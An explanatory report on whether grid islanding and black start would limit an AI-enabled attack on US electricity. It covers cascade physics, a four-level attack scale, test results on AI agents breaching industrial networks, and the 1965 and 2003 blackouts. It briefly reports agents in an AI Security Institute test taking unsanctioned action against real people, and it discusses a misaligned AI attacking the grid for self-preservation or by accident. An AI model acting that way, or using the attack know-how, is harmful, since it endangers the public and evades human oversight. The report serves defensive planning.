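# Islandable power grids and black start: how far they would limit an AI attack on electricity

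## How power grids balance, collapse and come back

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines and local wires that supplies a region with electricity. An islandable grid is one that its operators can split into pieces, called islands, each running on its own power plants. Black start is the procedure for restarting a grid that has lost all power and can't draw any from outside. Both are meant to keep the blackout small and short after an attack succeeds, but neither keeps an attacker out.

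Governments now tell utilities to plan for that case. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that adversaries had already embedded themselves in critical systems and telecommunications networks, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*. If nobody can rule out a successful attack on electricity, the question is whether utilities can build and run the grid to limit the loss. A capable AI system makes this harder because it might strike many utilities at once and keep interfering while crews repair the damage. Much of the answer depends on ordinary engineering, particularly on why one failed power line sometimes blacks out several states.

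### From power plant to customer

Power plants generate electricity at roughly 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to between 230,000 and 765,000 for the long-distance network, called transmission, because higher voltage wastes less energy as heat in the lines. Transmission lines meet at substations, which are fenced yards full of switches and transformers. Near the customers, other transformers lower the voltage again for distribution, the local wires that bring 120 and 240 volts to American homes. The U.S. system had more than 7,300 power plants, nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line and 145 million customers, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016).

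In the 48 contiguous states these parts form three grids, called interconnections: one east of the Rockies, one to the west, and one covering most of Texas. All the conventional generators inside an interconnection turn in step. Only a few small direct-current links join the interconnections, so a disturbance that starts in Ohio can reach New York but not California.

Alternating current divides among all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (the opposition a line offers to alternating current), so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. When one line goes out of service, its share moves to the others immediately, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it. This is usually an advantage, because power has many routes around a broken line.

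### Frequency, inertia and voltage

Power lines don't store a useful amount of electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. Frequency shows whether they are keeping up. American generators push current back and forth 60 times a second, or 60 hertz. The generators slow down and the frequency falls if demand exceeds supply, and it rises if there is too much supply.

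What prevents a sudden collapse is inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in speed. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, compare it to a cyclist who stops pedalling and coasts. When a large plant fails, the remaining generators give up some of the energy stored in their rotation and cover the gap for a few seconds. The physics gives a simple formula for how fast frequency starts to fall:

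fall in hertz per second = 60 × missing power ÷ (2 × stored energy)

If a grid's machines hold 100,000 megawatt-seconds of energy and a 1,000-megawatt plant fails, frequency begins to fall at 0.3 hertz per second. With a tenth of the stored energy, as in a small island, the same loss makes it begin to fall at 3 hertz per second.

Those few seconds give slower equipment time to act. A governor, a device that senses a generator's speed, opens a valve to let more steam into the turbine. If that is not enough, automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers to reduce demand. According to Denholm and colleagues, load shedding starts at 59.5 hertz in most of the United States, less than 1 percent below normal, and at 59.3 in Texas. In the example above, if nothing else responded, the large grid would reach 59.5 hertz in about 1.7 seconds and the small one in about 0.17, which leaves very little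 time for a mechanical valve to open.

Grid operators must also keep voltage within limits. Frequency is normally almost the same across a whole interconnection, but voltage can sag in one city and stay normal in the next. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of alternating current that builds up magnetic and electric fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power does not travel far when lines are heavily loaded, so voltage can fall too low even in a region that imports plenty of electricity. Low voltage can damage motors and lead to collapse. High voltage can cause electric arcs and make generators disconnect, as it did in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

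Operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the sudden loss of any single line or generator, including the most important one. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state where it could survive another, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The rule works because equipment mostly fails one piece at a time, but an attacker who disconnected equipment at five substations in the same minute would go well beyond what the rule covers.

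### How a cascade spreads

Circuit breakers and protective relays provide most of the grid's protection. A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the current in a high-voltage line. A protective relay measures conditions on the line and signals the breaker to open, or "trip", when they look dangerous. The sequence can take less than a tenth of a second and involves no human action.

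The most common relay on transmission lines divides voltage by current. The result is normally high. When a tree touches the line or lightning strikes it, current jumps and voltage drops, so the result falls sharply and the relay trips the line. Each relay has three settings, or zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 percent of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, as a backup in case another relay fails, and acts after a second or two. Zones that reach further are triggered by a smaller drop in the result.

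A cascade is the uncontrolled loss of one grid element after another, and it usually begins with something minor, such as a single line tripping. That line's power moves to neighbouring lines. If one of them is overloaded, it trips too, and the remaining lines take on the load of both. *A network approach for power grid robustness against cascading failures* (2015) models this process, with breakers opening as soon as a line exceeds its capacity and the cascade stopping when no line is overloaded.

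In real cascades, relays can also make things worse by tripping overloaded lines that have no short circuit. The surviving lines carry unusually high current, which pulls their voltage down. Say voltage falls to 80 percent of normal while current doubles. Voltage divided by current is then 40 percent of its usual value, which may be low enough to fall inside zone 3. If it does, the relay measures the same value as it would for a distant short circuit and trips the line. That line might have carried the overload for many more minutes, long enough for an operator to notice and cut some demand.

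As lines disconnect, power surges back and forth over the ones that remain, and voltage and frequency swing. Generators have their own protection, which disconnects them before the swings can damage them. But each disconnected generator increases the power shortage, which lowers frequency further and trips more generators. Load shedding may or may not reduce demand fast enough to stop this. Eventually the grid breaks into fragments. A fragment where generation is close to demand can keep running, and the others go dark. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started. Any defence that relies on an operator's judgment therefore has to be used before the cascade starts.

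Utilities should keep their relays, even though relays can widen a blackout. Extreme swings in frequency can break turbine blades, and overloads can destroy transformers. Relays disconnect equipment to prevent such damage, so that the grid still has working equipment and can restart.

Relays sometimes fail in ways that nobody notices until the grid is under stress. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) cites an estimate that relays operating wrongly cause 70 percent of simultaneous outages of two grid elements, which N-1 does not cover. Simulations in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) produced smaller cascades when the chance of a hidden relay failure was 65 percent than when it was 0.2 percent. The faulty relays had disconnected large customers early on, which relieved the rest of the network. No real grid is that badly maintained, but operators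 can get the same relief by cutting load on purpose if they do it soon enough.

### Who controls the grid

No single organization runs the whole American grid. Balancing authorities, most of them utilities, are each responsible for matching supply to demand in one part of an interconnection. The U.S. Department of Energy counts more than 60 of them. In Texas, a single authority covers the entire interconnection.

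Control room operators see the grid through SCADA, a computer system that collects voltages, power flows and breaker positions from substations and sends commands back. They can use it to open a breaker a hundred miles away. Relays act on their own measurements, without a command from the control room. An attacker could therefore do harm either in the control room, by falsifying what operators see or sending commands in their name, or in the substations, by changing how the relays behave.

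Utilities try to keep these control networks apart from the office networks that handle email and billing. *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued jointly with CISA, the FBI and partners in other countries, distinguishes separation from isolation. Separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or routers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the control network from everything else and keep delivering the service. In the guidance's example, a fictitious transmission company isolates its control network in five steps. It first blocks remote workers, then staff who log in from elsewhere on the premises, then every link between office and control systems. Next it cuts the less important links to other control systems, including those of neighbouring grid companies, and finally all the rest.

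Isolating a control network takes more than pulling out a cable, because the network may rely on the office side for logins, clock signals or backups, and can fail when it loses them. Isolation also interrupts the data that a utility exchanges with its neighbours and its system operator, so staff have to do by hand what computers did before, possibly for a long time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set a target of three months in isolation with critical services still running, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA advises planning for "weeks to months".

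### Electrical spread and digital spread

A cascade and a computer intrusion can both spread from one utility to the next, but they take different routes. A cascade is a physical disturbance, a surge of power or a swing in voltage or frequency, that travels through power lines and weakens with distance. Open breakers stop it. In 2003, the cascade spread no further south or west once the Northeast had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, although lines and generators inside the Northeast kept tripping.

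Malware (hostile software) moves through data connections such as a vendor's remote access, a shared login system or a software update, and distance does not weaken it. An intruder can plant it at utilities in Oregon and Georgia, which belong to different interconnections, and trigger it at both in the same second.

So cutting the power lines between two areas stops a cascade but has no effect on malware. Stockton (2026) makes the strongest case for splitting the US grid into large islands during a war in *Weathering the Storm*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, but he concedes on the first page that islanding cannot stop malware from moving between utilities. Likewise, a utility that has unplugged every data cable will still be hit by its neighbour's power surge.

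Opening breakers to form islands offers no protection against a flaw in equipment that many utilities use. Even islands with perfect electrical boundaries could all go dark together if the same device failed in each of them. Stockton calls this "the functional equivalent of cascading blackouts".

### Three ways to respond and three ways to measure the loss

Controlled islanding means deliberately opening certain lines so that a cascade on one side cannot reach the other. It works only if each island can match its generation to its demand, which may require cutting off some customers.

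Black start begins with a generator that can start without grid power, often a hydroelectric plant or a small diesel engine. Operators use it to start a larger plant, reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand balanced, and join the restored sections of the grid as they grow.

Manual operation means sending crews to substations to work the breakers by hand when nobody can trust the computers, as Ukrainian utilities did after the attacks of 2015 and 2016.

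How far such measures limit the damage depends on how damage is measured. One way is to count the people who lose power. The 2003 blackout affected an area with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Another is to measure how long they go without it, which in 2003 was up to four days in parts of the United States. Engineers combine size and duration in a figure called unserved energy, the electricity that customers would have used but did not get. A loss of 10 gigawatts for one day comes to 240 gigawatt-hours, and so does a loss of 1 gigawatt for ten days. These outages are very different for the people affected, because a hospital's backup generator may last through one day but run out of fuel well before the tenth.

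The remaining measure, permanent damage, can easily outweigh the other two. Large power transformers are custom-built, and the Department of Energy, which Stockton cites, puts the wait for a new one at a year or longer. Islanding can reduce the number of people who lose power and black start can shorten the outage, but neither replaces a transformer. Restarting equipment that survived may take days or weeks, but a utility that has lost the transformers feeding a city cannot deliver electricity there even if it restarts every one of its power plants.

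## What an AI attack on the electricity supply could do

Any plan to use islands or a black start has to make assumptions about the attack. Operators whose computers still work might restart a region in a few days. If the computers don't work, or an intruder keeps opening breakers that crews have just closed, the restart takes far longer, and burned-out transformers can make it impossible. The table sorts attacks into four levels by their effect on the grid, whatever the attacker's method, because the effect determines which defences still work.

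| Level | What happens to the grid | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breakers open at many utilities at once | Closing them again, or a black start if the grid has collapsed |
| 2 | Control computers go blank or show false data | Working substations by hand while staff rebuild the computers |
| 3 | The attacker keeps interfering with the restoration | Removing the attacker, or restoring power without any network the attacker can reach |
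| 4 | Transformers, generators or other heavy equipment are beyond use | Repair or replacement, which can take a year or more |

### From open breakers to wrecked machines

A level 1 attack breaks nothing, so if the open breakers only cut off local customers, operators can close them from the control room once they understand what happened. The danger is a cascade, which can black out places the attacker never reached. Stockton considers cascades an unusually efficient weapon for China because one collapse would cut off ports, railways and thousands of water utilities without a separate attack on each.

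At level 2, operators can't trust their screens. False readings are harder to handle than wiped computers, which make the problem obvious, because a false reading can lead an operator to disconnect a healthy line or leave an overloaded one in service. The 2003 blackout gives some idea of the effect, although no attacker caused it. Stockton recounts that before the lines began to trip, wrong input data had disabled the program that estimated the state of the regional grid, and the alarm system in a local control room had failed. Attackers combined levels 1 and 2 in Ukraine in 2015.

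At Level 3, the attacker also prolongs the outage. Stockton assumes that an adversary would keep attacking to delay restoration for weeks. Suppose a region has lost 10 gigawatts and crews restore it at a steady rate over four days. Customers go without 480 gigawatt-hours. Now suppose the attacker collapses the restored part at the end of the second day, crews start again, and the attacker does the same two days later. If the crews' third attempt succeeds, the outage lasts eight days and unserved energy rises to 1,200 gigawatt-hours, two and a half times as much, without any damage to equipment.

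Level 4 is rare, but it has happened on a small scale outside the power industry. An intruder destroyed an Israeli food producer's compressors through its refrigeration controls, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The replacement compressors didn't match the old ones, so engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A high-voltage transformer would take much longer to replace.

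An attacker doesn't have to go through the levels in order. Drones could destroy transformers without anyone hacking a utility's computers, and Stockton thinks the gap between attack and defence is far wider for drones than for cyberattacks. American substations typically have fences, vehicle barriers and lighting, which don't stop drones.

### What a capable AI adds

The relevant AI systems are agents, meaning models that can operate a computer and carry out a long task on their own. They could remove the main obstacle human attackers have faced, a shortage of expertise.

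Wilson (2026) writes in *The AI cyber threat is already here*, a Financial Times article, that attacks on industrial equipment have historically taken specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning. The United States and Israel spent years preparing Stuxnet, the malware they used against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, and built a replica of the Iranian centrifuges to test it on. Most attackers don't prepare that thoroughly. The security company Kaspersky counted about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. Help Net Security reported that the attackers in those cases were the ones who understood the machinery well enough to break it.

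Utilities choose their own equipment, relay settings and network layouts, so a human team that has learned one utility's substations has to do much of the work again for the next. An AI could tailor attacks to each utility with little human labor. Stockton expects AI to help China plan and carry out "individualized attacks at scale".

This weakens one of the arguments for islands. A cascade saves an attacker from having to tailor the attack to each site. Splitting the grid removes that shortcut, so an attacker who wants to black out ten islands has to do serious damage in all ten. That might be ten times the work for human experts, but an AI developer can run ten copies of an agent as easily as one, so the extra cost may be little more than a larger computing bill. Islands would still confine the damage to those where the attack worked.

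AI agents also work quickly. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective and found other routes when something blocked them. In one case, a model went from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and laboratory results may not carry over to a working utility. But if the figure is even roughly right, a utility that plans to isolate its control network has to act on a warning, because an intruder may already be inside that network by the time staff have confirmed the intrusion and completed five disconnection steps.

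Speed probably matters most at level 3. If a restoration lasts several days, an attacker who can regain access within minutes after defenders remove them will have many chances to disrupt it, while one who needs weeks will have only one.

An agent can also spend a long time preparing an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports the view of Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, that attackers inside an industrial network could use AI to map it quietly without the time limits that human hackers face. Paul Shaver, a security specialist at Armadin, said that agents can already do this reconnaissance without necessarily setting off alerts.

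Much of the material for planning an attack is public. A threat intelligence company that Stockton cites counted more than 2,700 reports by Chinese organisations since 2010 on weaknesses in the US grid. One study from 2022 ranked substations in the western United States by how much their loss would disrupt the network. Stockton notes that some of this work may be defensive, and American engineers run similar simulations. An AI could combine this research with stolen network data and keep the result current. It could do the same with a stolen restoration plan, which lists the plants and lines a utility needs first.

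An AI still needs a way to reach the equipment. It can't open a breaker that has no data connection, and it can't interfere with a crew member operating equipment by hand in a substation unless it sends a drone.

### Attacks through demand

An attacker can also unbalance the grid by switching customers' equipment on or off. Switching on 1,000 megawatts of demand has the same initial effect on frequency as losing a 1,000-megawatt plant, and switching demand off has the opposite effect. The equipment could be a few very large loads, such as data centres, or many small devices that take commands over the internet.

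An electric water heater draws about 4.5 kilowatts, so an attacker would have to switch on about 220,000 of them to add 1,000 megawatts of demand. A large interconnection should survive that, because the N-1 rule already requires it to withstand the loss of a big plant. The attacker would need several times as many heaters, or would have to switch them on when the grid was already short of power.

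A small island is much easier to destabilise than a large grid. If its machines held a tenth of the large grid's stored energy, 22,000 heaters would make frequency fall just as fast. Islanding protects an area from its neighbours' disturbances but leaves it with less inertia to absorb disturbances from within. A grid also has less inertia in the early hours of a restart, when only a few generators are running.

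Stockton lists load manipulation among the ways China could cause severe frequency and voltage disturbances across a whole interconnection. The evidence for this threat so far comes from calculations, but criminals have already taken control of similar equipment in bulk. In 2026, hackers turned up the temperature on hundreds of supermarket freezers across Europe, and Wilson reports that British intelligence has since been securing tens of thousands more. A shop freezer draws something like a kilowatt, so the hijacked ones probably came to less than a thousandth of the demand in the water heater example. The attack should still worry grid operators because it reached so many machines in several countries. None of the machines belonged to a utility, so a utility could not have stopped the attack even by perfectly isolating its own control network.

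Solar panels and batteries raise the same problem on the supply side because they connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that often accept remote commands. In an industry survey that Stockton cites, more than 85 percent of utilities relied on inverters from companies with ties to the Chinese government and military.

### How AI models perform in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are mock networks that a model has to break through step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

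In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, on both ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network in front of the industrial controls, so the result is little evidence of how well it could handle the controls themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part.

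Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October includes no announcement of a later result for Cooling Tower, although both companies have released newer models since. The May figure is therefore better treated as a minimum than as the current state of the art.

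Both ranges are easier to attack than a real utility. They are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off an alarm. A success rate of 3 in 10 therefore doesn't give the odds of blacking out a city. But an attacker who strikes many utilities at once doesn't need good odds at any one of them. If fifty utilities were as poorly defended as the test range, an agent with that success rate would succeed against about fifteen.

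AISI also measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, so AISI can no longer use the test to find the limit of that model's abilities.

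Frenos tested the narrower ability to plan an attack on an industrial system. Its researchers ran ten models through nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. They gave the model information about the target and asked it to work out the steps to a given goal. Sabin reported that three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) succeeded in 36.2 percent.

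That spread is odd. Some models may have refused to cooperate, but Frenos withheld their names, so outsiders can't check. Frenos also sells security products, which gives it an interest in alarming results. And the plans were only on paper, so they weren't tested against obstacles such as a wrong password, a relay with unexpected settings or an operator who notices something strange. But Thomas said that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have raised the scores.

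Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery at water utilities and factories.

Restricting the best models delays the spread of their capabilities, but not for long. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is still four to seven months, freely available models should reach the level of the May results between September and December 2026.

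Models are also finding more software flaws, and a flaw in widely used equipment is the easiest way to hit many utilities at once. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* counted serious vulnerabilities from 21 prominent organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent more in May. Public disclosure helps defenders who can install the fixes, but utilities often can't do so quickly because testing or upgrading an industrial system may interrupt the service it runs. Rushed updates can also cause outages. Wilson reported that US officials blamed a rush to update software for outages in November that grounded the country's air traffic.

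### What attackers have done so far

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes tools that automate an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft. Signs of such an attack include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. The FBI advises organisations to let their systems cut off compromised accounts and machines automatically and have people review the decision afterwards.

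The methods in the notice break into websites, email and cloud accounts. They could give an attacker a foothold at a utility, but they don't operate breakers. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an AI-assisted attack that cut off electricity. AI-enabled attacks on power have not yet reached level 1 on the scale above.

Human groups have already done a good deal of the groundwork. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, reported that a group it calls Kamacite spent 2025 mapping control loops across US infrastructure, according to ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026). A control loop is the chain of sensor, controller and machine that keeps a physical process steady, and whoever has mapped one knows what to change to disturb it. Another group, Electrum, attacked wind and solar sites in Poland. Stockton adds Volt Typhoon, a Chinese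 campaign that has planted hidden access in American infrastructure for use in a crisis. An AI that obtained these maps and this access would start further ahead than the test models did.

### How big a change to expect

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Executives at several AI companies privately fear an AI-driven attack on banking, internet access, electricity or water over the same period, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*, which summarises a report by Axios. Stockton is concerned with an attack by a state rather than by runaway software, but also expects AI to let attackers exploit many known causes of cascading failures at once.

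Many people who deal with attacks for a living find talk of worst cases unhelpful. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told Wilson that the threat is less bad than people like to imagine but "worse than most people realise". He thinks that such talk draws attention away from states and criminals who are already using AI. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar view among experts who believe that familiar security measures can largely contain the risk. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) goes further and argues that AI executives are repeating a pattern from thirty years of failed predictions of cyber doom, in which the seriousness of the people who are worried is treated as evidence that they are right.

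Some data support the sceptics. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, counted 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025, and none was an automated hack run by AI. But the count stops in September, and the campaigns in the FBI's notice date from October at the latest. Extortionists are also a poor guide to wartime attackers. A criminal who can get in with a fake email has no reason to spend money on a more sophisticated method, whereas a state may save its best methods for years. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, suspects that China, Russia and the United States are all stockpiling undisclosed flaws, and told Wilson that outsiders see "only what they use".

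So the lack of an AI-caused blackout is decent evidence about what criminals are doing but weak evidence about what a state could do. Lawson's objection applies to the forecasts of six to twelve months, which come with little public reasoning about power grids. It is weaker against the laboratory results, whose design anyone can criticise.

For someone planning islands or a black start, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Lee himself wrote in September that state-backed groups are already mapping the physical controls of critical infrastructure (Lee 2026, *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). Neither camp gives a utility grounds to assume that an attack will hit only one company or end once the power is out. A sensible minimum is to plan for levels 1 and 2 at many utilities at once, with some interference during the repair. It is harder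 to decide how much destroyed equipment to assume, because that depends on drones and on knowledge of particular machines as well as on software.

### Would an AI want a long blackout?

The attackers so far have been people using AI as a tool. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might attack without being told to. Milder versions have already occurred. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

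An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to avoid a long blackout, since data centres need electricity. Some data centres have their own generators, which weakens that reason, but the generators still need fuel and spare parts from an economy that runs on the grid. The published work on grid defence barely covers this question, and utilities shouldn't count on an AI's self-interest to keep the power on. An AI could also cause a blackout without wanting one. Sabin notes that industrial equipment can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack may disrupt it. An agent that was only looking for data or computing power could therefore trip a plant by accident.

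## Splitting the grid into islands before a collapse spreads

Splitting the grid into islands can stop a collapse from spreading, but each island loses the imports that normally help a region through an emergency. If a region imports much of its electricity, some customers lose power when it separates, whether or not an attack follows.

### How operators make an island

Planners choose an island's boundary long before any emergency. They look for one that only a few lines cross, because operators will have to open a breaker on every one of these tie lines. Small islands often have too many tie lines. Stockton considered an island around the naval bases at Norfolk, Virginia, and rejected it, partly because operators would have to open so many breakers and partly because the area probably has too few power plants to supply even its most important customers.

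Planners then compare generation with demand inside the boundary, both on an ordinary day and at the worst hour of the year. A region that uses 12,000 megawatts, generates at most 10,000 and imports the rest would be 2,000 megawatts short as an island. Planners can move the boundary to include another power plant, or decide in advance which customers will lose power. Cutting only 2,000 megawatts of demand would leave every plant at full output, with nothing in reserve. If the largest generator produces 1,000 megawatts and the island has to survive its loss, operators must cut 3,000 megawatts, a quarter of all demand.

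They also need a trigger, which can be a measurement on the grid or an order from the government. If there is time, operators bring the flow on the tie lines close to zero before separating, by starting idle plants and cutting demand in stages. This also protects the neighbours. A neighbour exporting 2,000 megawatts would otherwise have that much surplus generation when the lines open, and the jump in voltage and frequency could make its generators disconnect. Stockton credits the advice to reduce imports gradually before separation to Steve Naumann, a former vice president of the power company Exelon.

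Operators then open the tie lines together. If they opened them one at a time, the remaining lines would take over the flow and might trip on overload at an unplanned time. Once the island has separated, a single control room has to balance its supply and demand. Governors and batteries handle small changes, and automatic load shedding handles large ones.

Rejoining islands takes as much care as separating them. Two islands run at slightly different frequencies, so their voltages rise and fall at different moments. Operators adjust generators until the voltage, frequency and point in the cycle match on both sides of an open breaker before closing it. A mismatch can damage equipment and trip generators, which may collapse the island. Utilities also match islands this way in ordinary restoration, when they rebuild a grid from separate pieces, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing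 the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017).

### How long automatic load shedding has

If an island separates before operators have closed the gap between supply and demand, frequency starts to fall at this rate:

df/dt = −ΔP × f0 ÷ (2H)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency in hertz per second, and f0 is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America. ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the island's generating capacity. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply that full capacity from their rotational energy alone. The formula is the same as the earlier one for falling frequency, but with the stored energy divided by the island's generating capacity.

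In the region above, ΔP is 0.2, because the missing 2,000 megawatts are a fifth of 10,000. If H is 4 seconds, frequency falls at 0.2 × 60 ÷ 8 = 1.5 hertz per second. If solar farms with ordinary inverters replace half of the spinning machines, H drops to about 2 seconds and frequency falls twice as fast.

| | H = 4 seconds | H = 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fall in frequency | 1.5 hertz per second | 3 hertz per second |
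| Time to 59.3 hertz, where load shedding starts | 0.47 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Time to 57.5 hertz, where generators may disconnect | 1.67 seconds | 0.83 seconds |

The northeastern United States used both thresholds in 2003. The times assume that nothing else responds, so automatic shedding has to remove 2,000 megawatts, a sixth of the region's demand, in the time between the last two rows, which is 1.2 seconds in the heavier island and 0.6 seconds in the lighter one.

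Each load-shedding relay measures frequency for several cycles to confirm that the drop is real, then opens the breakers of a preselected group of customers. If this takes 0.2 seconds, frequency falls another 0.3 hertz in the heavier island and 0.6 hertz in the lighter one before the first customers are disconnected. Utilities shed load in steps, each triggered at a lower frequency than the last, so frequency in the lighter island may pass several thresholds before the first step has any effect. The relays can then disconnect more demand than necessary, which makes frequency rise sharply.

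Reducing the shortfall before the split helps more than making relays slightly faster. If the lighter island separated with a shortfall of only 5 percent, its frequency would take 0.93 seconds to reach 59.3 hertz, and generators with some reserve might stop the fall before any customer lost power.

### The Northeast in 1965

The blackout of 9 November 1965 cut off an estimated 30 million people in the United States and Canada. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US agency that investigated it, traced it to a backup relay at a hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River in Ontario. Engineers had set the relay to trip at 375 megawatts, well below what its line could carry, and the operators didn't know about the setting. When normal fluctuations pushed the flow past that level, the relay disconnected the line. Four parallel lines to Toronto took over the load and tripped within about two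 and a half seconds. Roughly 1,500 megawatts that had been going to Toronto surged into New York instead, and the network broke into isolated sections within seconds.

Consolidated Edison, which supplied New York City, was still connected to neighbours that had too little generation. Its nominal reserve of about 1,100 megawatts was more than enough at first, but steam plants take minutes to raise their output. One large generator held about 350 megawatts of that reserve and added at most 110 before the system failed.

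Long Island's utility had been sending power to Consolidated Edison during the emergency. At about 5:23 p.m., seven minutes after the first line tripped, it cut the connection in what the Federal Power Commission called "a fruitless effort to save itself". Long Island went dark at 5:30. Its operators had probably acted too late, because frequency had been falling since the network broke up. They had also made things worse for New York City, which lost between 50 and 120 megawatts of supply and went dark at 5:28.

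Consolidated Edison's operators could have disconnected from the network by pushing eight buttons, according to Invention & Technology's *Learning from the Big Blackouts*. They chose to keep the ties closed and help the network, because industry guidance was to stay connected if at all possible and nobody had given them a frequency at which to disconnect. The Federal Power Commission thought a clear frequency display and a preset minimum frequency for disconnecting might have prevented the city's collapse. It also warned that a utility that disconnects too early harms neighbours that could still have been saved.

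One island survived because engineers had prepared it. At the St. Lawrence hydroelectric plant in northern New York, they had foreseen that the lines to distant customers might fail. When those lines failed, automatic equipment disconnected five of the plant's 16 generators, and the rest kept supplying nearby aluminium works and the city of Plattsburgh. At Niagara, nobody had planned for the loss of all five lines to Toronto. The isolated area on the New York side was left with far too much generation. Its steam plants then shut down to avoid damage from running too fast, which turned the surplus into a shortage.

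### The Northeast in 2003

By 2003 utilities had installed automatic load shedding across the region, partly because of the 1965 blackout, but it didn't save most of the islands that formed on 14 August. Eastern New York, including New York City, had been importing power when it broke away. Relays there shed 7,115 megawatts of load, including more than 40 percent of Consolidated Edison's, but frequency kept falling and the island collapsed. Ontario also collapsed after shedding about 7,800 megawatts in two steps.

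Power plants made the shortage worse. More than 500 generating units shut down in the blackout, 431 of them after the islands formed. Many had protection settings that disconnected them before load shedding could restore the balance, and some disconnected under conditions that didn't endanger them. Planners who want islands to survive should check those settings, which costs far less than new construction.

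Two large islands kept running, one covering most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces and the other mainly in western New York. Nobody had planned their boundaries. Stockton attributes their survival to "sheer good fortune", since supply happened to be close to demand in both.

That is right about how the islands formed, but operators had to work hard to keep New England running. It had been exporting about 600 megawatts to New York, so it began with a small surplus. Voltage then rose too high and later sagged. Operators started every fast-start generator they had and, within half an hour, manually disconnected about 500 megawatts of demand in Connecticut and western Massachusetts.

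The western New York island had the big hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence. Relays there shed so much load that, with extra hydropower from Ontario, frequency rose to 63.4 hertz and five nuclear units tripped. The island stabilized at roughly 5,700 megawatts of load, about half its earlier level, and crews later used it as a base for restoring New York and Ontario.

The official investigators also concluded that automatic equipment could not have separated a region in time to protect it. No measurement that day would have given a clear signal early enough, and separating the region could have set off swings as damaging as those it was meant to stop. This is the best evidence against relying on a last-second split, though it concerns one blackout and the equipment of 2003. Anyone who proposes such a scheme should still be able to show which measurement would have triggered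 it that afternoon, and when.

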